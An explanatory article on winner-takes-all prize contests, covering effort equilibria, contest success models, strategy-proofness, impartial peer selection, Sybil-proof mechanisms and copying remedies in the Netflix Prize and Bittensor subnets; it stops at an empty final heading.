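# Winner-takes-all contests: honesty, effort, collaboration and collusion when only the best entry is paid

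## What a winner-takes-all contest is

A winner-takes-all contest is a competition in which the organiser pays the whole prize for the top-ranked entry and nothing for the others. Economists study such contests with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

The Netflix Prize is an example. In 2006 Netflix, then a film-rental company, offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings at least 10 percent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. By the close in July 2009, more than 5,100 teams had sent in more than 43,000 entries, according to the closing notice reproduced in Gizmodo's *Netflix Prize Competition Comes to a Thrilling Conclusion*. The $1 million went to a single entry, from the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. Netflix also paid yearly progress prizes of $50,000 for the best result so far, if it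 improved enough on the previous one, according to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*.

A contest with n entrants has a prize budget V and a prize list, which gives the share of V that each place earns, from first to last. A winner-takes-all contest has the list (1, 0, ..., 0). In the running example, V = $100,000 and n = 4, so the winner earns $100,000 and the other three entrants earn nothing, however close they came to winning.

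### Effort, cost and equilibrium

Effort is whatever an entrant spends to improve the chance of winning, such as hours, money or computing time. *An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024), the opening chapter of a textbook, makes effort part of the definition of a contest: a situation in which several people compete for one or more prizes through costly actions. Entrants don't get back what they spend, whether or not they win. This is the main difference from an ordinary auction, where a losing bidder keeps the money.

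An entrant's expected payoff is therefore

(chance of winning) × V − (cost of effort).

Suppose each unit of effort costs $1,000. An entrant who puts in 20 units and has a 40 percent chance of winning the $100,000 prize has an expected profit of 0.4 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $20,000. The actual result will be either an $80,000 gain or a $20,000 loss. The formula fits only a risk-neutral entrant, meaning one who cares about the average profit and not about the spread of outcomes.

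Each entrant's chance of winning depends on everyone's effort, so the best effort for one entrant depends on how hard the others try. Game theorists analyze this using a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of strategies, one for each entrant, in which no one can gain by changing only their own.

For example, suppose each of the four entrants can either do nothing, at no cost, or work hard, at a cost of $20,000. The hardest worker wins, and the organiser draws lots among equals. If all four do nothing, each has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects $25,000. This is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could work hard, win for certain and clear $80,000. If all four work hard, each expects $25,000 − $20,000 = $5,000. This is an equilibrium, because anyone who stopped working hard would get nothing. All four would be richer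 if they all did nothing, but no one can bring that about by changing only their own conduct, so an equilibrium need not be an outcome that the participants like.

### Three models of who wins

Winner-takes-all contests can differ in how efforts determine the winner. Kirkegaard (2024) observes in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* that economists rely on a few "workhorse models" of this process because nobody has a tractable analysis of contests in general. The main models are the all-pay auction, the noisy tournament and the lottery contest, which differ in how much chance affects the outcome.

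In an **all-pay auction**, everyone bears the cost of their effort and the highest effort wins for certain. The name comes from an auction in which all bidders pay their bids but only the top bidder gets the object. The model fits when the organiser can observe effort, or a quality that follows directly from it, without error. *Contest Success Functions*, the textbook's next chapter (Beviá and Corchón, 2024), gives racing as an example of a contest that a little extra effort wins outright.

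In a **noisy tournament**, each entrant's score is effort plus a random shock, and the highest score wins. The shock stands for everything the entrant does not control, such as a lucky idea or a judge's mood. The model fits wherever equally good work can earn different scores. It goes back to *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), which treated careers inside a firm as contests in which skill and luck together decide who gets the top job. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) applies it to hiring, promotion and coding contests such as the Netflix Prize.

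The chance of winning takes a little work to write down. Say that every rival puts in effort e\* and that one entrant puts in e. Let F(x) be the probability that a shock falls at or below x. If the entrant draws a shock of x, any one rival falls short with probability F(e − e\* + x). All n − 1 rivals fall short with that probability raised to the power n − 1, because the shocks are independent. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the chance of winning:

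∫ F(e − e\* + x)ⁿ⁻¹ dF(x).

When e equals e\* this comes to exactly 1/n, as it should: among people who work equally hard, the luckiest wins.

In a **lottery contest**, an entrant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, so entrant i with effort eᵢ wins with probability eᵢ / (e₁ + ... + eₙ). Each unit of effort works like a raffle ticket. Beviá and Corchón credit the general idea of a function from everyone's efforts to everyone's chances to a 1980 paper by the economist Gordon Tullock, who had argued since 1967 that firms spend much of a monopoly's profit competing to obtain it. Many authors therefore call the lottery contest a "Tullock contest". The model fits when effort gives independent chances of success, or when outsiders know only that more spending helps.

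In the running example, the four entrants put in 20, 15, 10 and 5 units. For the noisy tournament, we assume the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 units. Each entrant's chance of winning is then proportional to exp(eᵢ/5), where eᵢ is the number of units entrant i puts in.

| Effort | Cost | Chance in the all-pay auction | Chance in the noisy tournament | Chance in the lottery contest |
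|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $20,000 | 100% | 64% | 40% |
| 15 | $15,000 | 0% | 24% | 30% |
| 10 | $10,000 | 0% | 9% | 20% |
| 5 | $5,000 | 0% | 3% | 10% |

The prize and the efforts are the same in every column, but the weakest entrant is certain to lose $5,000 in the all-pay auction and gains $5,000 on average in the lottery contest. These efforts are only illustrations, since sensible entrants would choose different ones under each model.

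The models are less distinct than the table makes them look. In *From monopoly to competition*, Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2025) use a version of the lottery contest that raises each effort to a power τ, so an entrant's chance of winning is eᵢ^τ divided by the sum of all the e^τ. They interpret τ as a measure of how well the organiser can observe effort. At τ = 1 this is the plain lottery contest, and the top entrant in the table wins 40 percent of the time. That entrant wins 53 percent of the time at τ = 2 and about 95 percent at τ = 10, which is close to an all-pay auction.

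"Winner-takes-all" can describe a contest's payment rule or its equilibrium. In *Tullock Contests in the Wild*, Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2025) praise lottery contests for their "non-winner-take-all equilibria", meaning that several participants keep investing and the most efficient one does not win every time. Only one participant collects the prize in each of these contests, so their payment rule is still winner-takes-all.

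### Why the rule is easy to run

The organiser only has to identify the best entry. A prize for rank depends on the order of the contestants, not the distance between them, and an order is easier to establish than a quantity. Lazear and Rosen argue that if rank is easier to observe than output, paying by rank is better than paying by output. They contrast salesmen, whose sales anyone can count and who typically earn a rate per sale, with executives, whose effect on the whole firm's profits is very hard to isolate.

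Paying only the winner requires even less information than paying by rank, because the order below first place does not matter. This reduces the judges' work when they have to compare entries in pairs, as they might with essays or designs. Each comparison eliminates one entry, so consistent judges can find the best of 1,000 entries in 999 comparisons, while putting all 1,000 in order can take more than 8,500. Judges also have fewer entries to check. Netflix's judges spent several weeks validating the winning submission, and would have needed much longer if every team had been owed money.

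The organiser also knows the bill in advance. It is V whether four people enter or 5,000, and however much better the best entry is than the rest. Under a piece rate, a fixed payment per unit of output, the bill grows with output, so the payer gains by understating output. An organiser who has promised V to somebody saves nothing by understating the quality of the entries. But V is due even when the best entry is poor, unless the organiser sets a minimum standard, as Netflix did with its 10 percent threshold.

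The organizer also doesn't have to put a price on quality. If Netflix had paid teams according to their accuracy, it would have had to decide what each hundredth of a percentage point was worth.

A winner-takes-all contest depends on a score that entrants can trust. The organiser doesn't need to know how good most of the entries are, but must identify the best one correctly. Suppose two entries deserve scores of 20.0 and 19.9, and a small error swaps them. Under winner-takes-all, the error moves the entire $100,000 from one person to the other. If the prize were paid in proportion to the scores, the same error would move a few hundred dollars at most.

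Netflix held back two sets of customer ratings. It used one for the public leaderboard and the other to decide the prize, so that a team could not win by tuning its program to the leaderboard. Gizmodo reported that a rival alliance, The Ensemble, reached 10.10 percent on the leaderboard four minutes before the deadline, against 10.09 percent for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. But Fortune's *Box Office Boffo for Brainiacs* (2009) recounts that the two teams had the same final score on the ratings that decided the prize.

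In Ryvkin and Drugov's model of a noisy tournament, ties have probability zero because shocks can take any value on a continuous range. Real organisers round scores, so they need a rule for ties. Netflix rounded its error measure to four decimal places, and its rules gave a tie to the earlier submission. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million prize because it had submitted 20 minutes before The Ensemble, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*. An organiser could instead split the prize or draw lots. The choice matters because entrants can exploit some tie rules by submitting copies.

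### Arrangements that look similar

Many contests pay several places. Deng and colleagues mention one that AMEX ran in 2022 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, which divided $100,000 among the first four finishers. A contest's prize structure is how it divides a fixed budget among the places, and winner-takes-all is the most unequal structure. With a budget of V = $100,000, paying shares of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) costs the organiser the same as paying (1, 0, 0, 0). But paying four places makes the contest somewhat harder to run, because the organiser must rank all four correctly.

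Under proportional sharing, the organiser pays each participant in proportion to their measured contribution. The entrant who supplies 20 of the 50 units in the table receives $40,000 for certain, which equals the average payment from a 40 percent chance of $100,000 in the lottery contest. Beviá and Corchón treat a share of the prize and a chance of winning it as interchangeable for most purposes, with exceptions such as contests that unfold over time and can bankrupt a contestant. The two differ for the organiser, because proportional sharing requires measuring everyone's contribution on a scale where "twice as much" means something.

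A race pays the first entrant to succeed, and quality beyond the threshold earns nothing extra. Bitcoin, the digital currency, runs such a race among "miners", computer operators who guess inputs to a scrambling function until one produces a small enough output. The first to succeed receives newly created coins. Garimidi and colleagues give the reward as 3.125 bitcoin, then worth over $300,000, and the network adjusts the difficulty so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes. Every guess is equally likely to succeed, so a miner's chance of being first equals that miner's share of all the guesses, exactly as in the lottery formula. An ordinary contest instead has a deadline, and the organiser compares the entries that have arrived by then. The Netflix Prize combined the two. The first team to announce a 10 percent improvement started a 30-day period in which others could try to beat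 it, as The New York Times' *Netflix Challenge Ends, But Winner Is in Doubt* (2009) explained.

The phrase "winner-take-all" is also used for markets, a usage that the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook popularised in the 1990s. In music or publishing, a performer or author only slightly better than the rest can earn many times as much, because each buyer has limited time and picks a favourite. Unlike in a contest, no organiser has promised a prize of fixed value V. The total income depends on what the public spends, and the runner-up usually still earns something.

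## In what sense the rule is strategy-proof

A rule is strategy-proof if honest conduct is best for each participant whatever the others do. This demands more than equilibrium, where each participant's conduct only has to be best against what the others are actually doing. Whether a winner-takes-all contest qualifies depends on which conduct counts as honest. People who call such a contest strategy-proof may be making any of three claims:

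- An entrant never gains by submitting a worse entry than the best one they have.
- An entrant never gains by lying about private information, such as how much they value the prize.
- An entrant's best level of effort is the same whatever the rivals do.

An organiser can usually make the claim about entries true by setting up the contest carefully. The claim about private information holds only if the winner pays in a particular way, and the claim about effort is false.

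### Submitting the best entry

Suppose Ana has finished two programs for a $100,000 coding contest and only has to decide which one to submit. One deserves a score of 80 and the other 72. If the best rival scores below 72, either program wins. If the best rival scores between 72 and 80, only the better program wins. If the best rival scores above 80, neither does. The better program therefore never does worse and sometimes does better, and Ana can work this out without knowing anything about her rivals.

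This argument assumes that the score is accurate, only rank counts, the contest stands alone, and submitting costs nothing. If any of these assumptions fails, Ana may gain by submitting the worse program.

Suppose first that the score is inaccurate. The organiser ranks programs on public test data, and Ana can tune her worse program to that data until it scores 85. She then has a better chance of winning with the worse program. Netflix guarded against this with its held-back ratings. Random error does no harm if it affects both programs equally, because adding the same error to 80 and to 72 leaves 80 ahead. But an entry with a lower average and a more variable score can be more likely to win, and a later section covers that case.

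The premise that only rank counts fails if winning has side effects. Suppose the organiser publishes the winning program, and Ana could sell the better of her two programs privately for $60,000 as long as it stays secret. If she is confident that either program would win, she should submit the worse one and sell the other, which earns her $160,000 instead of $100,000.

A second contest can give Ana a reason to hold work back. Suppose the organiser runs another $100,000 contest next month and doesn't accept the same program twice. The best rival will score 70 this month and 75 next month. If Ana submits the program that scores 80 now, she wins this month but loses next month with the 72. If she submits the 72 now and the 80 next month, she wins both. Netflix's yearly progress prizes created a similar temptation for any team that had two improvements ready at once.

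Finally, submitting may be expensive. Suppose entrants pay for the computing that their programs use in the final test, which is $30,000 for Ana's better program and $2,000 for her other one. If the better program has a 50 percent chance of winning the $100,000 prize and the other has a 30 percent chance, her expected profit is $20,000 from submitting the better program and $28,000 from submitting the other.

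### Telling the truth about private information

Economists call a rule incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting private information truthfully, whatever the others report. The standard example is an auction, where each bidder's private information is how much the item is worth to them. A single-item auction resembles a winner-takes-all contest in that one bidder gets everything.

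In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $90,000 to Ana, $70,000 to Ben and $40,000 to Cleo. If all three bid what the item is worth to them, Ana wins, pays $70,000 and gains $20,000. Any other bid above $70,000 would give her the same result, and a bid below $70,000 would lose her the item. Ben and Cleo get nothing by bidding honestly, but to win, either would have to outbid Ana and pay $90,000, which would lose Ben $20,000 and Cleo $50,000.

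In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If the highest rival bid is m, winning is worth v − m to a bidder who values the item at v. The bidder wants to win when v is above m and to lose when it is below, and a bid of exactly v achieves both.

Honesty doesn't follow from giving everything to one person. If the winner paid their own bid, Ana would gain nothing by bidding $90,000 honestly and $19,000 by bidding $71,000. Nor does honesty require that the top bidder always win. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, use a classic result by the economist Roger Myerson, which covers any rule under which a higher bid never reduces the bidder's chance of winning. If x(z) is the chance of winning with a bid of z, honest bidding is best when a bidder with value v pays

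v · x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

When the top bidder always wins, x(z) is 0 for bids below m and 1 for bids above it. The integral is then v − m and the payment is m, the second-highest bid. Other rules, including lotteries, also have payments that make honest bidding optimal. Pan and colleagues' main theorem, covered in the next section, singles out the second-price auction once bidders can use false identities.

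Contests instead work as if every bidder paid their own bid, win or lose. Pan and colleagues point out that a lottery with this kind of payment is not incentive compatible. Suppose Ana values an item at $100,000, her only rival bids $25,000, and each bidder's chance of winning is their share of the total bids. If Ana bids her true value, she wins 80 percent of the time and loses $20,000 on average. If she bids $25,000, she wins half the time and gains $25,000 on average.

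Most contests don't ask entrants for private information, but an organiser who wants to avoid wasted work would need some of it. Cavallo and Jain (2012), in *Efficient Crowdsourcing Contests*, consider how many people should work on a task when only the best result is useful. In one of their cases, everyone has the same skill, and each full effort produces a result whose value is equally likely to be anything from zero to v. The best of m results is then worth v · m/(m + 1) on average. If v is $160,000 and a full effort costs $10,000, the average net gain is $90,000 with three workers, about $86,700 with two and $88,000 with four.

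When skills differ, the organiser should choose the most skilled people, so it matters whether people report their skill honestly. Cavallo and Jain found a payment scheme that produces the efficient amount of work, balances the budget and leaves nobody worse off on average for taking part, but only if skill is known. They proved that no scheme can do all of this when skill is private, unless people commit to taking part before they learn their own skill. Their scheme also pays everyone whom the efficient plan assigns work, so it is not winner-takes-all.

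### Effort depends on rivals

Suppose that Ana and one rival compete for $100,000, and each unit of effort costs $1,000. In an all-pay auction, Ana's best reply is to put in one unit more than her rival, until that would cost more than the prize. In a lottery contest, if she puts in e units and her rival puts in R, her expected profit in thousands of dollars is

100 · e/(e + R) − e.

One more unit of effort raises the first term by about 100R/(e + R)² and costs 1. She should add effort until the two are equal, at e = 10√R − R.

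| Rival's effort | Ana's best effort in the all-pay auction | Ana's best effort in the lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 25 | 26 | 25 |
| 64 | 65 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the lottery contest, no single level of effort is best for Ana whatever her rival does. She should work harder as her rival's effort rises from 4 units to 25, and less hard as it rises further. In a second-price auction she can ignore the other bidders because her bid doesn't set the price she pays, but in a contest her effort determines both her chance of winning and her cost.

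### When contestants judge each other

So far the judge has been an outsider. In peer review, professional prizes and some workplaces, the contestants judge each other and can raise their own chances by marking down their rivals.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev each nominate one of the others for a prize. The person with the most nominations wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Ben nominates Cleo, Cleo nominates Dev, and Dev nominates Ana. Ana thinks that Cleo deserves the prize. If she nominates Cleo, Cleo wins with two nominations. If she nominates Ben instead, each of the four has one nomination and Ana wins the tie.

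People do mark down their rivals in experiments. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students stuff envelopes for half an hour in groups of eight. The students counted and rated each other's work, and in some sessions these reports helped decide who won a $25 bonus for the best output. In those sessions, a student maximised their chance of winning by reporting zero for every rival. On average students did not go that far, but they credited each other with about two fewer envelopes than an independent letter carrier did, after adjusting for quality. Some of this was not strategic, since they still undercounted by almost one envelope when there was a bonus that their reports did not affect.

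The distortion grows with the stakes. In a field experiment in West Bengal, India, reported in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025), workers packed tomatoes in competing groups of three. One set of 90 workers rated each other's packing. The winner in each group first earned either 200 or 800 rupees more than each of the others, and the workers then switched to the other scheme. With the small gap, the average quality rating was 77 percent from peers and 83 percent from an expert. With the large gap, it was 51 percent from peers and 72 percent from the expert. Across the main peer-rated groups, the peers' ranking differed from the expert's in about 30 to 40 percent of cases. The expert was one experienced packer, so his ratings are not a perfect standard, but he had no stake in the result. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and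 Helbing, 2016) also found that competition led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers, although it encouraged more innovative work.

### Impartial selection

One remedy is a rule under which a contestant's judgments cannot affect that contestant's own chance of winning. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call such a rule impartial. They assume that each person's only selfish interest is in winning, and that each also has an honest opinion about who deserves the prize. Under an impartial rule, nobody gains by hiding that opinion.

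An impartial rule cannot always pick the most-nominated person, and if it doesn't use chance, it can pick someone with no nominations over someone who has one. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves this with two people. Suppose Ana and Ben nominate each other, and the rule picks Ana. If Ben then withdraws his nomination, an impartial rule cannot make him the winner, so Ana still wins with no nominations to Ben's one. The paper extends the result to any number of contestants and any fixed number of winners short of everybody. In all these cases, no impartial rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee that the winners' nominations add up to any fraction of the highest possible total.

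Their proof relies on people being able to abstain. Holzman and Moulin require everyone to nominate exactly one other person, and prove that even then an impartial rule cannot do both of the following:

- always choose a person whom everyone else nominates
- never choose a person whom nobody nominates.

For example, an organiser with seven contestants could make Ana the default winner and ignore her nomination. Anyone else needs at least four of the other six nominations to win. A contestant whom all the others nominate always wins under this rule, but if nobody else gets four nominations, Ana wins even if nobody nominated her.

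Holzman and Moulin also propose a method that treats contestants more equally. The organiser divides them into districts, and a contestant becomes a finalist if a majority of their own district nominates them. The finalist with the most nominations from non-finalists wins. The method still needs a default winner in case no contestant gets a majority in their district.

A rule that uses chance can guarantee more. Alon and colleagues' method randomly splits the contestants into judges and candidates, and the candidate with the most nominations from judges wins. Judges cannot win and candidates' nominations do not count, so nobody can help themselves by lying. Suppose the most popular contestant has 10 nominations. This person has a one-in-two chance of being a candidate, in which case an average of 5 of their nominations come from judges. The winner has at least as many nominations from judges,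 so the winner's expected total is at least ½ × 5 = 2.5, a quarter of the highest total.

The method does no better than a quarter if there is only one nomination, since that nomination counts only if the nominee is a candidate and the nominator is a judge. Fischer and Klimm (2013) calculated in *Optimal Impartial Selection* that the guarantee rises to about 44 percent when the most popular person has 10 nominations, and about 48 percent when they have 100. The guarantee cannot exceed 50 percent, because the most popular person is a judge half the time and the candidates may then have no support.

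Fischer and Klimm's own method considers the contestants one at a time in a random order, keeping a provisional winner. A new person replaces the provisional winner if they have more nominations from the people before them, not counting any from the provisional winner. A contestant's nominations therefore count only once that contestant is out of the running. This method guarantees half of the highest total on average, and no impartial rule can guarantee more. Suppose again that Ana and Ben nominate each other. At least one of them, say Ben, has at most a one-half chance of winning. If Ben withdraws his nomination, an impartial rule cannot change his chance, but he is now the only person with a nomination, so the winner has on average at most half of the highest total.

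The guarantees improve if everyone must nominate exactly one person. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) shows that the random-order method then guarantees two-thirds. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) lists a slightly better method and an upper bound of three-quarters.

| Nominations per person | Method | Guaranteed share of the highest total | Ceiling for any impartial rule |
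|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Judges and candidates | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Any number | Random order | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exactly one | Random order | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Exactly one | Best known method | about 0.669 | 3/4 |

These are averages in the worst case, which usually involves few nominations. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) shows that the random-order method approaches three-quarters when the most popular person has many nominations, even if people can nominate any number of others. An outside prediction of the winner can also help. Cembrano and colleagues put the predicted winner last in the order. When everyone nominates exactly one person, this guarantees a winner with the most nominations if the prediction is right, and with at least half that number if it is wrong.

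Impartiality removes the reason to lie, but it doesn't encourage careful judgment, since a careless nomination doesn't hurt the nominator. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey, lists rewards and audits as alternatives, though most research is on impartial rules. Fischer and Klimm describe a trial by the US National Science Foundation in which grant applicants reviewed each other's proposals. An applicant's chances depended partly on how well their reviews agreed with other people's. This rewarded careful reviewing, but it also gave applicants a reason to guess what others would write.

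Contestants may also care which rival wins. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies contestants who would like a friend to win if they cannot, and would hate to see an enemy win. If the organiser does not know who is a friend or enemy of whom, no rule can both make honesty best for everyone and always choose a deserving winner when there is one. If the organiser knows who is neutral towards whom, it can count only neutral people's reports, which works if every two contestants have at least one neutral colleague in common.

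Alon and colleagues mention that an organiser could instead pay each loser as much as the prize is worth, so that nobody minds losing and everyone can vote honestly. With four contestants and a $100,000 prize this would cost $400,000, and the contest would no longer be winner-takes-all.

### Why organisers still call the rule strategy-proof

Contest organisers can reply that the claim about entries is the one they need. A coding contest's organiser wants the best program anyone has written, and doesn't need to know how skilled the entrants are or how much they value the prize. The organiser can also make most of the premises true by using hidden test data, free entry, a single deadline and judges who are not competing. An entrant's effort depends on the rivals, but working less is not dishonest.

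This is a good reply for contests in which an outsider can score the finished work. It does not show that the contest will produce good work, because a team that expects to lose may not write a program at all. It also fails when the entry is itself a report of private information. In a forecasting contest, entrants submit probabilities for future events and can sometimes improve their chance of finishing first by exaggerating them.

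## False identities, duplicate entries and copying

In the examples so far, each person submits one entry under one name. Online, an organiser often cannot enforce this, because a new account costs little or nothing. Computer scientists call taking part under several identities a Sybil attack, after the 1973 book *Sybil*, about a woman with multiple personalities. A rule is Sybil-proof if nobody gains by using several identities. Pan and colleagues note that ticket resellers get around limits on tickets per buyer by buying under many names.

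### Why lower prizes invite duplicates

Suppose a contest pays $700 for first place and $300 for second. Ana's program scores 80 and Ben's, the next best, scores 74. If each submits one program, Ana earns $700 and Ben earns $300. But Ana can also change a few lines of her program and submit the altered copy from a second account. If the copy scores 79.9, she takes both prizes and Ben gets nothing. Checking identity documents might not help, because Ana could ask a friend to submit the copy.

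If a contest pays a single $1,000 prize and Ana's program is the best, she wins $1,000 whether she submits one copy of it or two. Duplicates don't help Ben either, since every copy of his program loses to Ana's.

The same reasoning rules out every other fixed prize list. Whoever has the best program can fill all the paid places with copies and collect the whole budget, so copying gains them nothing only if first place already receives the whole budget. In the running example, with shares of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), Ana earns $40,000 from one entry and $100,000 from four. If duplicates are free and undetectable, a contest with four announced prizes is in practice winner-takes-all.

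This argument assumes that the scoring is accurate and that the organiser ranks all the entries on a single task. If luck affects the scores, each extra entry gives another chance at a high score, as a later section explains. If the organiser pays separate prizes for separate tasks, one person may need several entries to win them all.

Proportional sharing is Sybil-proof only if the organiser pays for something that duplicates cannot multiply. Suppose Ana does 20 of the 50 units of work in a contest that pays for work, as Bitcoin in effect does. She earns 40 percent of the budget whether she uses one account or splits the work evenly between two. But if the organiser pays for the quality of finished entries, and Ana's program earns 20 of the 50 points, an identical copy earns her another 20. Her share then rises from 40 percent to 57 percent (40 of 70 points).

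Garimidi and colleagues make the same point about lottery contests, which are Sybil-proof because splitting one's effort across identities leaves the chance of winning unchanged. That result depends on the formula. In the version that raises each effort to a power τ, Ana's 20 units against rivals with 15, 10 and 5 give her a 33 percent chance at τ = 0.5, and two accounts with 10 units each would give her 41 percent. At τ = 2, splitting would cut her chance from 53 to 36 percent.

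### Why only the second-price auction resists false bidders

Pan and colleagues asked which rules for allocating a single item are Sybil-proof when each bidder privately knows what the item is worth to them. They imposed five requirements:

- A bidder who bids zero pays nothing.
- The rule always gives away the whole item. They call this non-wastefulness.
- A bidder's chances depend on the bids and not on who made them. This is symmetry.
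- Honest bidding is best whatever the others bid. This is incentive compatibility.
- An honest bidder never gains by adding one more account, whatever that account bids. This is Sybil-proofness.

They proved that only the second-price auction, with ties broken at random, meets all five.

A free draw is the simplest rule that fails to deter false identities. Suppose an item is worth $90,000 to Ana and $70,000 to Ben, and the organiser tosses a coin. If Ana enters a second account, her chance rises from one-half to two-thirds, which is worth $15,000 to her. In a second-price auction, she wins and pays Ben's bid of $70,000. Adding a false bid below $70,000 changes nothing, and adding one of $80,000 makes her pay $10,000 more.

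More sophisticated lotteries favour high bidders and set payments so that honest bidding is best, but they fail too. Suppose Ana values the item at $90,000, each rival values it at $50,000, and the rule never gives Ana more than an 80 percent chance of winning. Her rivals share the remaining chance equally. If she has one rival and adds a false account that bids $50,000, that account wins at least 10 percent of the time. It pays at most $50,000 per win on average, so she gains an average of at least $40,000 when it wins, which gives the account an expected profit of at least $4,000.

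The organiser can deter her only if an extra rival account costs her at least $4,000 in some other way. So an honest Ana must expect at least $4,000 less against two rivals than against one. By the same argument, a third rival must lower her expected gain by at least another $2,667, a fourth by at least $2,000, and so on. The sum of these reductions grows without limit, and with about 117,000 rivals it exceeds $90,000, which is more than Ana could gain from the item. The 80 percent cap is therefore impossible, as is any other cap below 100 percent.

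The rest of the proof applies this to two bidders. Ana almost always wins against a large enough crowd of $50,000 bidders, so she gains nearly $40,000. Extra rivals never help her, so she must gain at least $40,000 against one. In general, she must gain at least the difference between her value and Ben's. Now suppose Ben's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $90,000. That minimum then averages $45,000. Ana's actual gain has the same average, because swapping the two bids would swap the bidders' chances of winning, and those chances always add up to one. She must therefore gain exactly the difference, which happens only if the higher bidder always wins. Pan and colleagues then extend the result to any number of bidders.

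Other rules become possible if the organiser gives up a requirement. Without non-wastefulness, the organiser can set a minimum price. It can also run a lottery in which the chance that anyone wins halves with each extra bidder, from 25 percent with two bidders to 12.5 percent with three, so a bidder who adds a false account lowers their own total chance of winning. The theorem also doesn't extend to several identical items when each bidder wants only one. With three items, the organiser can choose three of the top four bidders at random if the fourth-highest bid is at least a third of the highest.

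### A weaker guarantee that allows lotteries

The theorem requires that a false account never help a bidder, whatever the others bid. Pan and colleagues also consider a weaker, Bayesian version, in which a false account must not help on average, given the bidder's beliefs about the others and assuming that the others each bid honestly under one name. Some lotteries meet this weaker requirement.

Their example is a lottery whose ticket price rises with the number of bids. If at least two bids reach the ticket price, the organiser draws lots among those bidders and the winner pays the ticket price. Otherwise the organiser holds a second-price auction. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000, the ticket price is $75,000 with four bids and $80,000 with five. With four bidders, the lottery takes place about 26 percent of the time.

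Suppose Ana values the item at $90,000, Ben values it at $85,000, and the other two bidders value it far below the ticket price. Ana has a one-half chance of gaining $15,000, so her expected gain is $7,500. Bidding $90,000 from a false account as well would raise her chance to two-thirds, but it would also raise the price to $80,000, so her expected gain would fall to $6,667.

If all three rivals valued the item at $85,000, the false account would raise Ana's expected gain from $3,750 to $4,000, so the rule is not Sybil-proof in the strict sense. But Ana does not know her rivals' values when she bids, and on average the false account loses her money. Bidders also expect to do at least as well under this rule as in a second-price auction.

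### What carries over to prize contests

Pan and colleagues' theorem covers bidders who pay for an item that is worth different amounts to different people. In a prize contest, the organiser pays, the $100,000 is worth the same to everyone, and entrants submit work instead of bids. The theorem therefore does not prove that winner-takes-all is the only Sybil-proof contest. The lottery contest is also Sybil-proof, which doesn't contradict the theorem because a lottery in which everyone pays their bid is not incentive compatible, as the previous section showed.

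The central idea of the proof still applies. If a rule gives anything to entrants other than the best one, the best entrant may be able to collect it under a false identity. The $300 second prize is a simple example.

### Copying someone else's entry

A Sybil-proof rule keeps contestants from gaining by entering their own work under several names, but it does not stop them from entering someone else's work as their own. Copiers need to see good entries while there is still money to win, which is easy in contests that run continuously and publish the leading entry.

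Suppose Ana spends $20,000 on a program that would win $100,000, nine people copy it, and the organiser splits ties evenly. Each of the ten receives $10,000, so Ana loses $10,000. If she expects this, she will not write the program. Splitting ties also makes Sybil attacks profitable again, even with only one prize. If Ana submits her program under ten names, she holds 10 of the 19 tied entries and receives about $52,600, but the copiers can also enter under extra names.

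One remedy is to award ties to the earliest entry, as Netflix did. This is easy on a blockchain, which keeps a public record of the order of events. Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays competing AI developers in its own currency, TAO. Each of its "subnets" has its own contest. Developers, called miners, submit work from accounts called hotkeys, and participants called validators score it. On one subnet, Distil, miners try to reproduce a large language model in a much smaller one. According to Distil's *How It Works*, validators compute a digital fingerprint of each model's files, and the first account to register a fingerprint owns it.

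However, changing one number in a file gives it a new fingerprint, and a slightly altered model may happen to score slightly better than the original. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024) describes a subnet that gave about 96 percent of its reward to the best model of a given size. Its designers reasoned that, without a minimum improvement, a miner could win by downloading the top model and barely changing it, so they required a newer model to cut the leader's error by at least 0.5 percent. Distil requires a 1 percent cut. If the leader's error is 0.0972, a challenger's must be below 0.0963, so a model with an error of 0.0965 earns nothing even though it is better than the leader.

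Under a margin, small improvements earn nothing on their own. With the 0.5 percent rule, a miner with five separate improvements of 0.1 percent each would still fall just short. A margin also gives the leader a reason to keep better models secret. Suppose Ana leads and then trains a better model. Publishing it would earn her nothing extra, since she already receives the reward, and would give her rivals a better starting point. Macrocosmos' designers recognised that a miner's best plan was to lead with one model and hold several stronger ones in reserve, and called this a design flaw. In August 2024 they began a parallel contest with a margin of 0.1 percent and planned another version in which the margin shrinks over time.

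Macrocosmos uses different remedies on another subnet, Apex. According to its *Subnet 1 Apex*, the winner's code stays hidden for a set period so that nobody can copy it immediately. The reward for the leading entry shrinks the longer it goes unbeaten, which gives a leader who is holding back a better entry a reason to submit it.

### Affine's claims

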